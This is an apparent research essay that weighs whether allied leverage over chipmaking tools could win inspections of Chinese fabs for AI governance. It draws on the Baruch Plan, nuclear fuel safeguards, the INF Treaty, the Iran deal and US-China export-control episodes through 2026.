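Suppose the allies use their leverage to get a lopsided agreement worth only 0.2 a year to China, cheating is worth 3 a year, and r is 10%. While China needs the tools, it would also lose 1 a year if the agreement collapsed, so the agreement can survive a delay of about three and a half years in catching cheating. Once China no longer needs the tools, that added loss disappears, and inspectors must catch cheating within about eight months. If the agreement were worth 0.5 a year to China, inspectors would have about 22 months. The allies would therefore do better to use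 their temporary advantage to start an agreement that China has some reason to like, because one-sided terms would make the agreement more fragile.

Detection also affects whether governments bargain seriously. The Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections in the 1950s, and Fearon describes the arms control talks of that decade as not very serious. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere was easier to agree on because each side could detect the other's tests without sending inspectors. A fab is harder to monitor from outside, so better verification methods might help a chip agreement as much as more leverage would.

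The allies could also penalize leaving, for example by agreeing in advance to restrict trade with China if it expelled the inspectors. Suppose China loses only 1 unit by joining but then loses 0.2 a year to inspections forever, which is equivalent to losing 2 today. A penalty of 3 would keep China in after it no longer needed the tools. But China would foresee this and would join only if access to the tools was worth at least 3 at the start, so it would accept with four years of dependence left and refuse with three. A penalty can sustain an agreement after China stops benefiting from it, but the allies have to offer China enough early on to make up for the lasting burden of inspections.

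Even if staying in the agreement were worthwhile for China, it might threaten to leave to get better terms. Fearon notes that bargaining problems can return when relative power shifts, and that some international agreements schedule their own renegotiation. A review every few years would let China ask for less intrusive inspections, or more access to American sites, without first expelling inspectors. The allies would probably have to give up something at each review, and they would need something other than tools left to offer.

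## What nuclear history shows about turning supply power into inspections

The toy model uses invented numbers, but governments have faced much the same problem with nuclear technology since 1946. Several times, one country has asked another to admit inspectors while holding something the other wanted or feared. The results range from outright refusal to inspectors living for years at the gate of a rival's missile factory.

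### The atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It also dominated the raw material. A trust run by General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the American bomb project, controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, according to Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American offer to a United Nations commission that June. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would eventually give up its bombs. But according to the text of the speech, published as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), it would stop making them only after a system of control had been agreed on and "put into effective operation", and punishments had been set for violators. One of the authority's earliest tasks would be a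 complete survey of the world's uranium and thorium.

This order of steps suited the Americans much better than the Soviets. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls it a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States would learn about Soviet resources at the start, while giving up little of its own, and could then abandon the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He objected that the plan asked it to show both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

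The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with an immediate ban on atomic weapons and existing bombs destroyed within three months. Governments would consider how to enforce the ban only after it took effect, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office. The Americans rejected this too, because they would have had to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building a bomb.

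The Soviet government did not reject inspection in principle. Documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action against itself. But he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and historians doubt that he wanted an agreement at all. He opposed foreign missions on Soviet territory and thought he could catch up with the United States or offset its bombs with larger conventional forces. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the Soviet bomb.

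In December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb gave US negotiators less bargaining power than they had expected. Secretary of State James Byrnes turned to international control in late 1945 after realising that the bomb was not helping in talks with the Soviets. The stockpile was also tiny. Zaidi and Dafoe report that a US war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs, when the country had about seven.

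### How long the Americans thought they had

American estimates of when the Soviets would get the bomb ranged from two years to never. Groves gave three different estimates within three months in 1945, the longest being 15 to 20 years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take about five years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

The official US forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate over time. In October 1946, the agency that became the CIA expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, the CIA considered mid-1953 most likely, and it repeated that estimate five days before the Soviet test in August 1949, according to Steury (2005), *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, records that CIA analysts gave the same estimate after the test, three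 days before Truman announced that the Soviets had a bomb.

The analysts went wrong mainly because they trusted the supply monopoly. They knew that the Soviet Union lacked high-grade uranium ore and that Western governments were restricting exports of the equipment for processing it, so they concluded that the programme must be moving slowly. The best evidence against this came from a supplier in early 1947, when an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no use except in producing uranium metal, and shipping documents showed it going to a Soviet uranium plant. The analysts calculated that this was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month, but decided that the Soviets could not have the ore to make that much.

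The Soviets did have uranium ore, from poorer deposits in the Urals that were good enough. Gordin thinks the ore shortage and the state of Soviet industry did slow the project, as Groves had predicted. But Groves had not allowed for Stalin's ability to force a ruined economy to put the bomb before everything else. Forecasts about Chinese scanners that rest on how hard it is to buy Zeiss mirrors could be wrong for a similar reason, though a scanner has to work cheaply for years, while a bomb has to work only once.

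The long forecasts also affected diplomacy. Zaidi and Dafoe find that many American officials were not very worried about an arms race, because they expected to keep the monopoly for years and to stay ahead after that. This confidence gave them less reason to use the bargaining power that the monopoly provided.

By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American government had lost whatever hope it had in the Baruch Plan and was negotiating for propaganda purposes, as were the Soviets. They think the talks would have failed even if both governments had handled them better. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 LessWrong essay that applies the story to AI, instead describes the negotiations as dragging on until the Soviet nuclear test ended the chance of an agreement. The American nuclear monopoly lasted three years beyond mid-1946 and got the United States no inspections.

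### Russell's argument for using the monopoly

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the United States should use its atomic monopoly much more forcefully. In *The Atomic Bomb*, an article begun three days after the destruction of Hiroshima, Russell (1945) wrote that the Americans could use their "temporary superiority" to insist that every country outside a close alliance with them disarm, though this might require one or two short wars. He preferred an international authority that countries joined freely, but expected neither the United States nor the Soviet Union to accept one.

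Russell's argument is the closest historical parallel to the case for using the tool monopoly before it ends. He saw a temporary advantage, a danger that would outlast it, and a chance to set up lasting controls while the advantage remained.

Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, shows that Russell's public position was a conditional threat that the West would go to war unless the Soviets accepted international controls. Later writers often accused him of wanting to attack the Soviet Union. Perkins also distinguishes people who make such a threat expecting it to work from those who expect a war. Until 1947 Russell expected it to work. In a speech that December, he proposed that a powerful alliance tell the Soviet Union to join on its terms or face war, and was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce".

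Russell later lost that confidence. In March 1948, after a communist coup in Czechoslovakia and with the Soviets still refusing the Baruch Plan, he still favoured the threat but did not say whether he thought it would work. In a private letter that May, he no longer thought the Soviets would yield without war. In June, he argued in an article that they would have to be defeated, or "so daunted by the situation as to submit to international inspection".

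Russell was right that the American nuclear monopoly would be short, but he became steadily less sure that the Soviets would give in. If they refused, the United States would have to carry out a terrible threat or drop it before the monopoly ended. Russell said in a 1959 interview that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called."

Nobody tried Russell's policy, so we don't know whether it would have worked. Refusing to repair a scanner is a far more believable threat than atomic war, because the allies could bear the consequences of carrying it out. But China could decide to go without the repairs rather than accept inspections.

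### Selling uranium with inspectors attached

The United States had more success when it had something to sell. Most nuclear power stations run on enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the easily split isotope than natural uranium. Enrichment plants were enormous and expensive, and the United States and the Soviet Union had a near-monopoly on them until 1970, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE International.

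From the mid-1950s the United States sold reactors and fuel to friendly countries on condition that they accepted safeguards, meaning records and inspections to check that nobody diverted the material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, gradually took over the inspections. Customers generally agreed to the condition, which was fairly easy to accept because it applied only to what the Americans had supplied. A customer could still build other nuclear plants without letting inspectors in. India did so, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from an uninspected reactor supplied by Canada.

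By then American dominance was fading. In March 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to set up their own enrichment company, Urenco. France led another European group, Eurodif, and the Soviet Union began selling enrichment to Western Europe. In 1974 the United States stopped taking new orders because its plants were fully booked. This gave customers who had assumed they could always buy American fuel a good reason to look elsewhere.

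Congress responded to the Indian test with stricter export terms. *Public Law 95-242* (U.S. Congress, 1978), the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, required customers without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, including those that used no American equipment. Countries that refused would lose American nuclear exports after a grace period of up to two years. In return, the law promised a reliable fuel supply to countries that followed non-proliferation policies. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, this promise was meant to discourage them from building their own enrichment plants and to make the stricter terms more attractive.

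Many customers complied, but they often gave up little by doing so because they had already joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required the same safeguards. The countries that had not joined were the important test cases.

India refused. The United States had promised fuel for a power station at Tarapur, near Mumbai, and in 1980 President Carter approved another shipment despite the new law. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply Tarapur instead. The existing safeguards on the station continued, but India did not open its other plants. South Africa also refused, lost its American fuel and found other fuel in Europe.

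The European Community also resisted renegotiating its agreement with the United States and giving Washington a say over what it did with used American fuel. American presidents avoided a break by waiving the requirement each year until a new agreement came into force in 1996.

In 1981 GAO found that the law's short-term impact had been limited, partly because it was not widely accepted abroad. In another report, *Evaluation of Selected Features of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law and Policy*, GAO noted that some countries were developing their own fuel industries for energy security. It also doubted that the United States needed a new enrichment plant to meet foreign demand. Customers were apparently leaving for reasons other than a lack of American capacity.

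Full safeguards eventually became a normal condition of nuclear imports, but only after other suppliers adopted the rule. In 1992 the main exporting countries agreed to require them for new sales. India still refused to accept them, and in 2008, after it had waited 30 years, the exporters exempted it. It got access to foreign fuel and kept its military plants closed to inspectors.

The original condition therefore outlasted the monopoly that had made it possible. Rival sellers had their own reasons to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and the 1968 treaty separately obliged most customers to accept inspections. Neither helped when a country became its own supplier. Pakistan built an enrichment plant using designs that the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from a Dutch contractor that worked for Urenco, and it never let inspectors into the plant.

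American influence over the terms of nuclear trade has continued to decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* links this to the relative decline of the American nuclear industry and to some important states being unwilling to accept further limits. Bell and Tretter (2023) expect the United States to find it harder to make and uphold non-proliferation deals, and to have to "pay more" for those it gets.

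### Inspectors at the missile factory

The Soviet Union finally accepted intrusive inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, in which it and the United States agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and made short-notice visits to declared sites. Up to 30 Americans at a time could live beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and check what left the plant. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

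Each country had thousands of nuclear weapons that could reach the other, so neither had a monopoly to trade, and neither had to expose itself while the other kept a decisive advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe list parity between the superpowers among the very different circumstances in which the 1946 talks might have succeeded, because parity would have made a symmetric bargain easier to find.

But parity does not explain the timing, because the two arsenals had been roughly equal for more than a decade while the Soviets kept resisting this kind of inspection. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted better relations with the West and relief from military spending. Soviet officials had already accepted some inspections of military exercises in 1986.

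Pressure also played a part. In 1979 NATO announced that it would put 572 new American missiles in Europe and offered to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles. When deployment began in 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks. They returned in 1985 and eventually gave up 1,846 missiles in exchange for 846 American ones. People who favour conditional leverage can fairly cite this case, because NATO carried out its threat and then kept its promise to reverse the deployment in a deal.

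Reciprocity made the Americans more cautious too. They had demanded the right to inspect almost anywhere at short notice, but in 1987, once the Soviets seemed ready to agree, they narrowed the demand. American intelligence agencies and defence contractors did not want Soviet inspectors in their sensitive buildings. Chipmakers such as Intel would probably react the same way if China asked for equal access.

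The inspections ran for their full 13 years and ended in 2001. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

### Iran and the deal that the stronger side left

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a much more direct exchange of inspections for sanctions relief. The power of the United States and its partners came from banking and trade, not from a monopoly on anything Iran needed for its nuclear programme. Washington had helped to cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half by threatening to exclude foreign banks and companies from the American financial system.

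Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment and give the IAEA more access. It also agreed to 20 years of monitoring at the workshops that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. This monitoring is probably the closest precedent for inspecting factories that make chip tools. Inspectors tracked the equipment from the workshop onwards so that Iran could not secretly build a second enrichment plant with uncounted machines.

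The United States and its partners lifted many of their sanctions in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed Iran's first steps. They also let Iran keep some enrichment, which it had refused to give up despite years of pressure. The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was respecting the main limits.

The United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then exceeded them in stages. In February 2021 it ended the additional access, and that April it started enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. In 2022 it removed some of the agency's cameras. Even without the promised relief, Iran still allowed the more basic inspections it owed under the Non-Proliferation Treaty until Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and United Nations sanctions returned that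 September. In 2026 the United States and Iran went to war.

The deal failed even though the stronger side still had its leverage. American sanctions were as powerful in 2018 as they had been in 2015, which is partly why a new president thought he could get a better agreement. For China, this would be the most worrying part. Iran had also declared to inspectors all three of the main sites that the United States bombed in 2025. Foreign intelligence services would have known about the sites anyway, but a Chinese general could still use the bombing as a strong argument against declaring fabs.

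### The pressure that never shows up

These cases are a biased sample because they include only countries that were determined enough to get into a dispute. Pressure may work best on countries that never start one.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) tested this idea on countries around the world between 1950 and 2000. In the late 1970s, American laws made the threat of sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes more believable. After that, sanctions generally failed to stop programmes already under way, but the threat deterred other countries from starting one, especially those that depended on the United States for trade and security.

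The failures of sanctions can be more visible than their successes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 countries consider building a nuclear bomb and the threat of sanctions deters 16 of them. The other four go ahead because they depend little on the United States, and they continue despite sanctions. The public record then shows sanctions failing all four times they were imposed, even though the threat deterred most of the countries.

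Nicholas Miller of Brown University reports that nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. Other things changed in those years, including the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Miller also found that more dependent countries were more likely to abstain from starting a programme.

Pressure can sometimes stop a nuclear programme that has already begun. Case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller 2014) suggest that this works only if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Taiwan, which relied on American protection, gave way. Pressure is even less likely to work once a country has finished its weapons. Saunders (2019) notes that most nuclear experts, including Miller, thought it was already too late to persuade North Korea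 to give up its bombs.

The finding only modestly supports the case for a bargain over chip tools. It means the long list of failed sanctions probably understates how effective threats can be. But China does not rely on the United States for its security, its toolmaking programme is well under way, and after years of controls it is very unlikely to underestimate the risk of more. Miller's results suggest using the tool monopoly on countries that have not yet built an advanced chip industry. The allies could require those countries to accept inspections before supplying the tools for their first advanced fab.

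### How the cases compare with chip tools

| Case | Source of bargaining power | What the stronger side or sides asked | What they offered | Did the other side accept inspection? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic monopoly, 1946 | The only atomic bombs and most known uranium | International control, beginning with a survey of uranium | American bombs and know-how, at the end | No, except in a form it could veto | No agreement; the monopoly ended in 1949 |
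| Enriched uranium, from the 1950s | Most of the supply outside the communist countries | Safeguards on American supplies, then from 1978 on all peaceful nuclear work | Reactors and fuel | Widely on supplies; India and South Africa refused the wider demand | Yes, with help from a treaty and rival suppliers |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Missiles on both sides, with no monopoly | Destruction of missiles and inspections at factories | The same in return | Yes | Inspections ran their full 13 years; the treaty ended in 2019 |
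| Iran, 2015 | Control of access to banks and oil markets | Limits on enrichment and monitoring of centrifuge production | Relief from sanctions | Yes | Full access ended in 2021, after the United States had withdrawn |

The Baruch Plan politically resembles a bargain over chip tools. In 1946 the United States, which had a temporary monopoly on the atomic bomb, asked a determined Soviet Union to reveal its secrets early and trust that the reward would follow. A full list of the tools in Chinese fabs would be much like the survey of Soviet uranium. The allies can make a better offer, because a Chinese fab could receive parts and repairs every month, while the Soviets would have had to wait until the end for anything of value. But secret chip production is harder to detect than an atomic test.

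The INF Treaty shows that a great power will let a rival's inspectors stand at the gate of a strategic factory. Those inspectors were looking for missiles several metres long, which is much easier than counting chips. The United States and the Soviet Union also gave up the same kind of weapon, whereas nothing China could give up would match the allies' tools as closely. A similar treaty would therefore have to set limits on AI and use chip inspections to check them.

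Like China, Iran had reason to fear that the United States would break its promises, but Iran was far weaker and had nothing like China's rare earths to retaliate with. Washington could also lift and restore its sanctions on Iran almost at will, while the allies could not easily take back a scanner once it was in China.

The uranium trade is the closest match to the trade in chipmaking tools, because a few suppliers sold something customers needed repeatedly. It is also the clearest case of inspections outlasting a monopoly. But the United States attached safeguards to its first sales, when customers had little to hide and no other seller. ASML has already sold China hundreds of scanners without requiring safeguards. Asking now for inspectors in every advanced fab, regardless of who made its machines, would be much more like the 1978 law, which came after customers had bought their reactors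 and found other suppliers. Even then, those suppliers were foreign governments that could be persuaded to adopt the same rule, whereas China's new suppliers are Chinese.

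## What chip controls have obtained from China since 2022

American officials have visited Chinese companies on and off for more than twenty years to see what became of goods bought from the United States. These visits, called end-use checks, are the closest thing to inspections that China has accepted under export controls. Beijing has blocked them for years at a time and then allowed dozens of them, so they offer more direct evidence of what pressure can achieve than the cases involving uranium or missiles.

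### The visits China agreed to in 2004

In the most common kind of check, US Commerce Department staff visit the foreign company after a shipment arrives to verify where the item is and how the company is using it (GAO 2004). Other checks take place before export to confirm that the buyer is genuine. Both kinds need help from the buyer's government, and China obstructed them for years until 2004.

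In April 2004 the U.S. and Chinese commerce ministries agreed on procedures for the visits. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004) presented this as a way to increase high-technology exports to China. *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004) reports that in October Kenneth Juster, then in charge of export controls, told reporters that American teams were meeting no resistance and had found no misused goods. Juster also said that countries could expect more flexible licensing only if they gave access.

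This was an open policy of conditional access, and China accepted it. But relations were much better in 2004 than they are now, and the visits mostly concerned ordinary goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers.

Three years later the United States applied the same idea to chipmaking tools. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) examined a programme that let selected Chinese companies receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each purchase. In return, the companies had to let American officials review their records and visit their sites. Three companies qualified to receive chipmaking equipment and materials.

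The companies had agreed to the visits, but their government had not, and in September 2008 the two governments were still negotiating over on-site reviews under the programme. The Commerce Department planned to rely on the 2004 understanding in the meantime. GAO thought this was unsuitable because an ordinary end-use check covers only the use stated on a licence, while the new reviews were meant to be more comprehensive. GAO recommended suspending the programme until China agreed to the reviews, but the department refused.

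This is the closest precedent for trading tools for inspections, but it was a weak test. Chinese fabs could already buy most of the same equipment under ordinary licences, so the programme mainly offered them less paperwork. By June 2008 only one of the three companies had used it to get tools. It does show that an offer to the fabs is not enough, because even a company that badly wants the tools needs Beijing's permission to let foreign officials in.

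### The deadline of October 2022

China later stopped cooperating again. Commerce official Kevin Kurland said in written testimony that before October 2022 the Chinese government had not allowed an end-use check "in over two years", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security made a government's sustained obstruction of checks a reason for putting a company on the Entity List, even if the company itself had done nothing wrong (*Revisions to the Unverified List*, 2022). Exporters need a licence to sell American goods to a company on that list, and officials often refuse. The bureau already kept both this list and the much milder Unverified List. Exporters to a company on the Unverified List lose the use of licence exceptions and must do extra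 paperwork.

The law firm Akin Gump's guide *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains the timetable. If officials could not complete a check within 60 days of requesting it, the company would go on the Unverified List. If its government was still blocking the check 60 days after that, the Bureau would start the process of moving the company to the Entity List. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second period began when the policy was announced and ended on 6 December. On the day of the announcement, the Bureau also added 31 Chinese companies and institutions to the Unverified List, including the memory maker YMTC and a subsidiary of the toolmaker Naura.

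China began to cooperate before the deadline. On 6 December Alan Estevez, who then ran the Bureau, said the rule was meant to "drive better behavior" and was doing so, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). Ten days later the Bureau took 26 Chinese companies and institutions off the Unverified List because it had been able to verify them. The 26 names, listed in the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022), include 11 of the 31 added in October.

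Kurland counted more than 130 completed checks in China in the year after the announcement. In August 2023 the Bureau cleared another 33 companies in China and five other countries, and in October 2024 it cleared one more Chinese company, according to FinIntegrity.

The change may have been slightly less sudden than Kurland's testimony suggests. On the day it announced the new policy, the Bureau also removed nine Chinese companies from the Unverified List because it had verified them. That is hard to reconcile with two years without a single check, so China had probably started to relent earlier in 2022. Even so, the increase from almost no visits to more than 130 in a year was large, and American officials had stated both the consequences of refusing and how to avoid them.

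Russia faced the same rule but continued to prevent checks. In December 2022 the Bureau responded by moving nine Russian companies to the Entity List, and the rest of the Russian companies on the Unverified List followed. By then, sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine had already cut Russian buyers off from most American technology, so they had little left to lose from a further listing, while Chinese companies still had American supplies to lose. The comparison is rough, since Russia was also at war, but it supports the claim that a threat to cut off supplies works only while the target depends on them.

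### The toolmaker that passed its check

Critics of leverage would predict that China would refuse visits unless it trusted the United States to leave compliant companies alone. One case gave China good reason for distrust. The scanner maker SMEE was among the 26 that the Bureau verified and removed from the Unverified List in December 2022, but the Bureau put it on the Entity List the same day.

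It did the same to YMTC, which is not among the 26 it had verified. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) gave reasons unrelated to blocked checks for both decisions. The official notice had warned that a cleared company could still be listed later. So the United States kept its narrow promise to take companies that passed their checks off the Unverified List, but passing did not protect a company that American officials wanted to restrict for another reason.

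China kept allowing visits anyway. This counts against a strong form of the assurance argument, that a target concedes nothing unless it trusts the state coercing it about everything. Most of the organizations that passed got what the Bureau had promised, and apparently that was enough. They included universities, a drug manufacturer and an engine maker, few of which had much reason to expect to be treated as SMEE was.

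The lesson is less encouraging for advanced fabs because, as with SMEE, the United States wants to restrict them whether or not they cooperate with inspectors. A Chinese official deciding whether to open SMIC's newest fab could reasonably doubt that SMEE gained anything by admitting the Americans.

### What an end-use check leaves out

An end-use check covers only a particular imported item. If a fab bought an American etching tool, an official could confirm that the tool was in the building named on the licence, but would have no general right to count the Chinese-made tools beside it, see how many wafers the fab processed, or trace where the finished chips went.

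The host government also schedules the visits, so it knows when the officials are coming. The checks apply only to American exports, so a fab that bought nothing from the United States would never be checked.

The number of checks is also small. Kurland's 130 checks covered every kind of controlled export to one of the world's largest manufacturing countries. The Bureau completed more than 1,500 checks worldwide in 2023.

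All this makes the visits much easier to accept than inspectors who stay in a fab for years. China gave up some pride and a little information, and its companies could go on buying. This is roughly the kind of minor concession that is possible between adversaries under Drezner's theory. The episode is therefore good evidence that China will let American officials into its companies under a specific threat, but it is little evidence of whether China would accept the monitoring a treaty would need.

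The Bureau published its first sweeping controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools on the same day as its rule setting a deadline for checks. The controls applied across China and set no condition that a fab could meet to have them lifted. The deadline rule led to the verification of dozens of companies within ten weeks. The sweeping controls, which never required inspections, have led to none in four years.

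### The chips that Beijing told companies not to buy

In 2025 the United States started to trade away some of the access it had been withholding. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers, reducing its performance to stay within American limits. In April the Trump administration required a licence for it, which stopped sales. In July the administration reversed course, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to China's resuming exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

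Beijing's reaction was cool. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. In December Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in exchange for a 25% share. Nine months later, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not reaching China. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while China tried to build its own chips, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

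The United States traded access to its chips for minerals and money, then found that China did not want many of the chips. That looks like a bad sign for plans to trade access to chipmaking tools for something as unwelcome as inspections.

However, China can replace foreign AI chips more easily than foreign chipmaking tools. Huawei makes AI chips, so each H200 sold in China may displace a Huawei sale. Chinese immersion scanners are still in trials, so fabs keep buying ASML's. Beijing has told companies to avoid foreign goods mainly where it has a domestic industry to protect.

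Supporters of a bargain can take some comfort from that distinction, but it also means they have less time. Bessent thought Chinese chips were probably "many years behind", and China still turned down better ones. If Beijing treats scanners the same way, the offer of foreign machines could lose much of its value once Chinese scanners are usable, well before they are as good as ASML's. China already requires fabs to buy half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic firms, which suggests it may treat scanners this way.

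### China's turn to withhold

China had the clearest success with supply pressure in these years. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chipmaking tools and memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These metals are used in semiconductors and weapons.

A larger confrontation began on 29 September 2025, when the United States automatically extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by companies on it. This would have closed the loophole that Huawei's affiliates had used to get immersion scanners. Ten days later China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many goods containing 0.1% or more Chinese rare earths by value. It would decide case by case whether to allow exports for making the most advanced chips and the tools that produce them. Trump threatened an additional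 100% tariff.

The two presidents met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to ease trade restrictions. China suspended its new rare-earth controls for a year and also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The United States suspended the ownership rule for a year and lowered some tariffs.

China used its hold on minerals to get the United States to suspend an export control within about a month of announcing it. Supporters of using the tool monopoly can fairly cite this as a case where conditional leverage worked.

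But China's demand was much smaller than a demand to admit inspectors. Suspending a rule takes one decision in Washington, and Beijing can verify it by reading the official notice. The episode also confirms that China is willing to retaliate with rare earths.

### Three summits and a new rule

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At the May meeting in Beijing, they set up a Board of Trade to discuss tariffs, but neither side signed anything on AI.

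After three days of talks in Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Because the channel depends on what each government chooses to report, it would help with an accident that both sides wanted to contain, but neither side could use it to check a factory.

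The timing makes it doubtful that the export controls brought China to this point. Much the same controls were in force in May, when the talks on AI produced nothing. The difference by September was greater alarm about AI.

Washington then tightened the controls just before the next meeting. On 15 November it announced licence requirements for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explained that remote computing should not let buyers get around the limits on shipping chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the Bureau's measure of processing power, which works out at roughly 760 H200 chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese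 customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there would pass them on.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It offered China no way to earn relief. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to China Money Network, which also quoted Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, as saying that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". If she is right, a believable promise to add no more controls for a time would be valuable to China, and the allies could offer it without delivering any scanners. The events of that week made such a promise harder to believe. The Treasury had helped write the new rule, and its secretary sat beside Trump at the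 meeting.

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not agree on a definition. Bessent said both wanted humans involved in any major military action that used AI. Neither government explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). On the same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

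Neither fab inspections nor chipmaking tools appear among the outcomes CBS News reported from Washington, in Bessent's account of Shenzhen, or in China Money Network's summary of the Chinese statement. The leaders could have discussed either subject privately, but they announced no result. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), expected both governments to begin with easier subjects such as farm trade.

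### What became of the mineral truce

China had threatened countermeasures, but it did not cut off minerals. On 24 November, five days after the meeting, it extended the expiring suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The first suspension lasted a year, but the extension runs for only two months, from 28 November to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

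A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the extension a sign of goodwill and flexibility. The extension also lets China keep threatening to reimpose the controls, because it can decide again in January after seeing what Washington does. A separate ban on supplying the American military has remained in force throughout.

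### Refusals and questions that nobody asked

The table sets out what each side withheld or offered, what it asked for and what it got.

| Episode | Withheld, threatened or offered | Asked in return | Granted | Was inspection part of the demand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-use visits, 2004 | More flexible American licensing | Visits to Chinese buyers | Agreed procedures and regular visits | Yes, for imported goods |
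| Trusted-buyer programme, 2007–08 | Chip tools without separate licences | Reviews at the buyers' sites | The companies agreed; Beijing had not by September 2008 | Yes |
| Deadline for checks, October 2022 | Threat of the Entity List | Checks within fixed periods | More than 130 checks in a year | Yes, for imported goods |
| Chip and tool controls, October 2022 | Advanced chips and tools | Nothing | Nothing | No |
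| H20 and H200, 2025 | Sales of Nvidia chips | Rare-earth magnets and a share of revenue | Magnet exports resumed, but few H200 orders | No |
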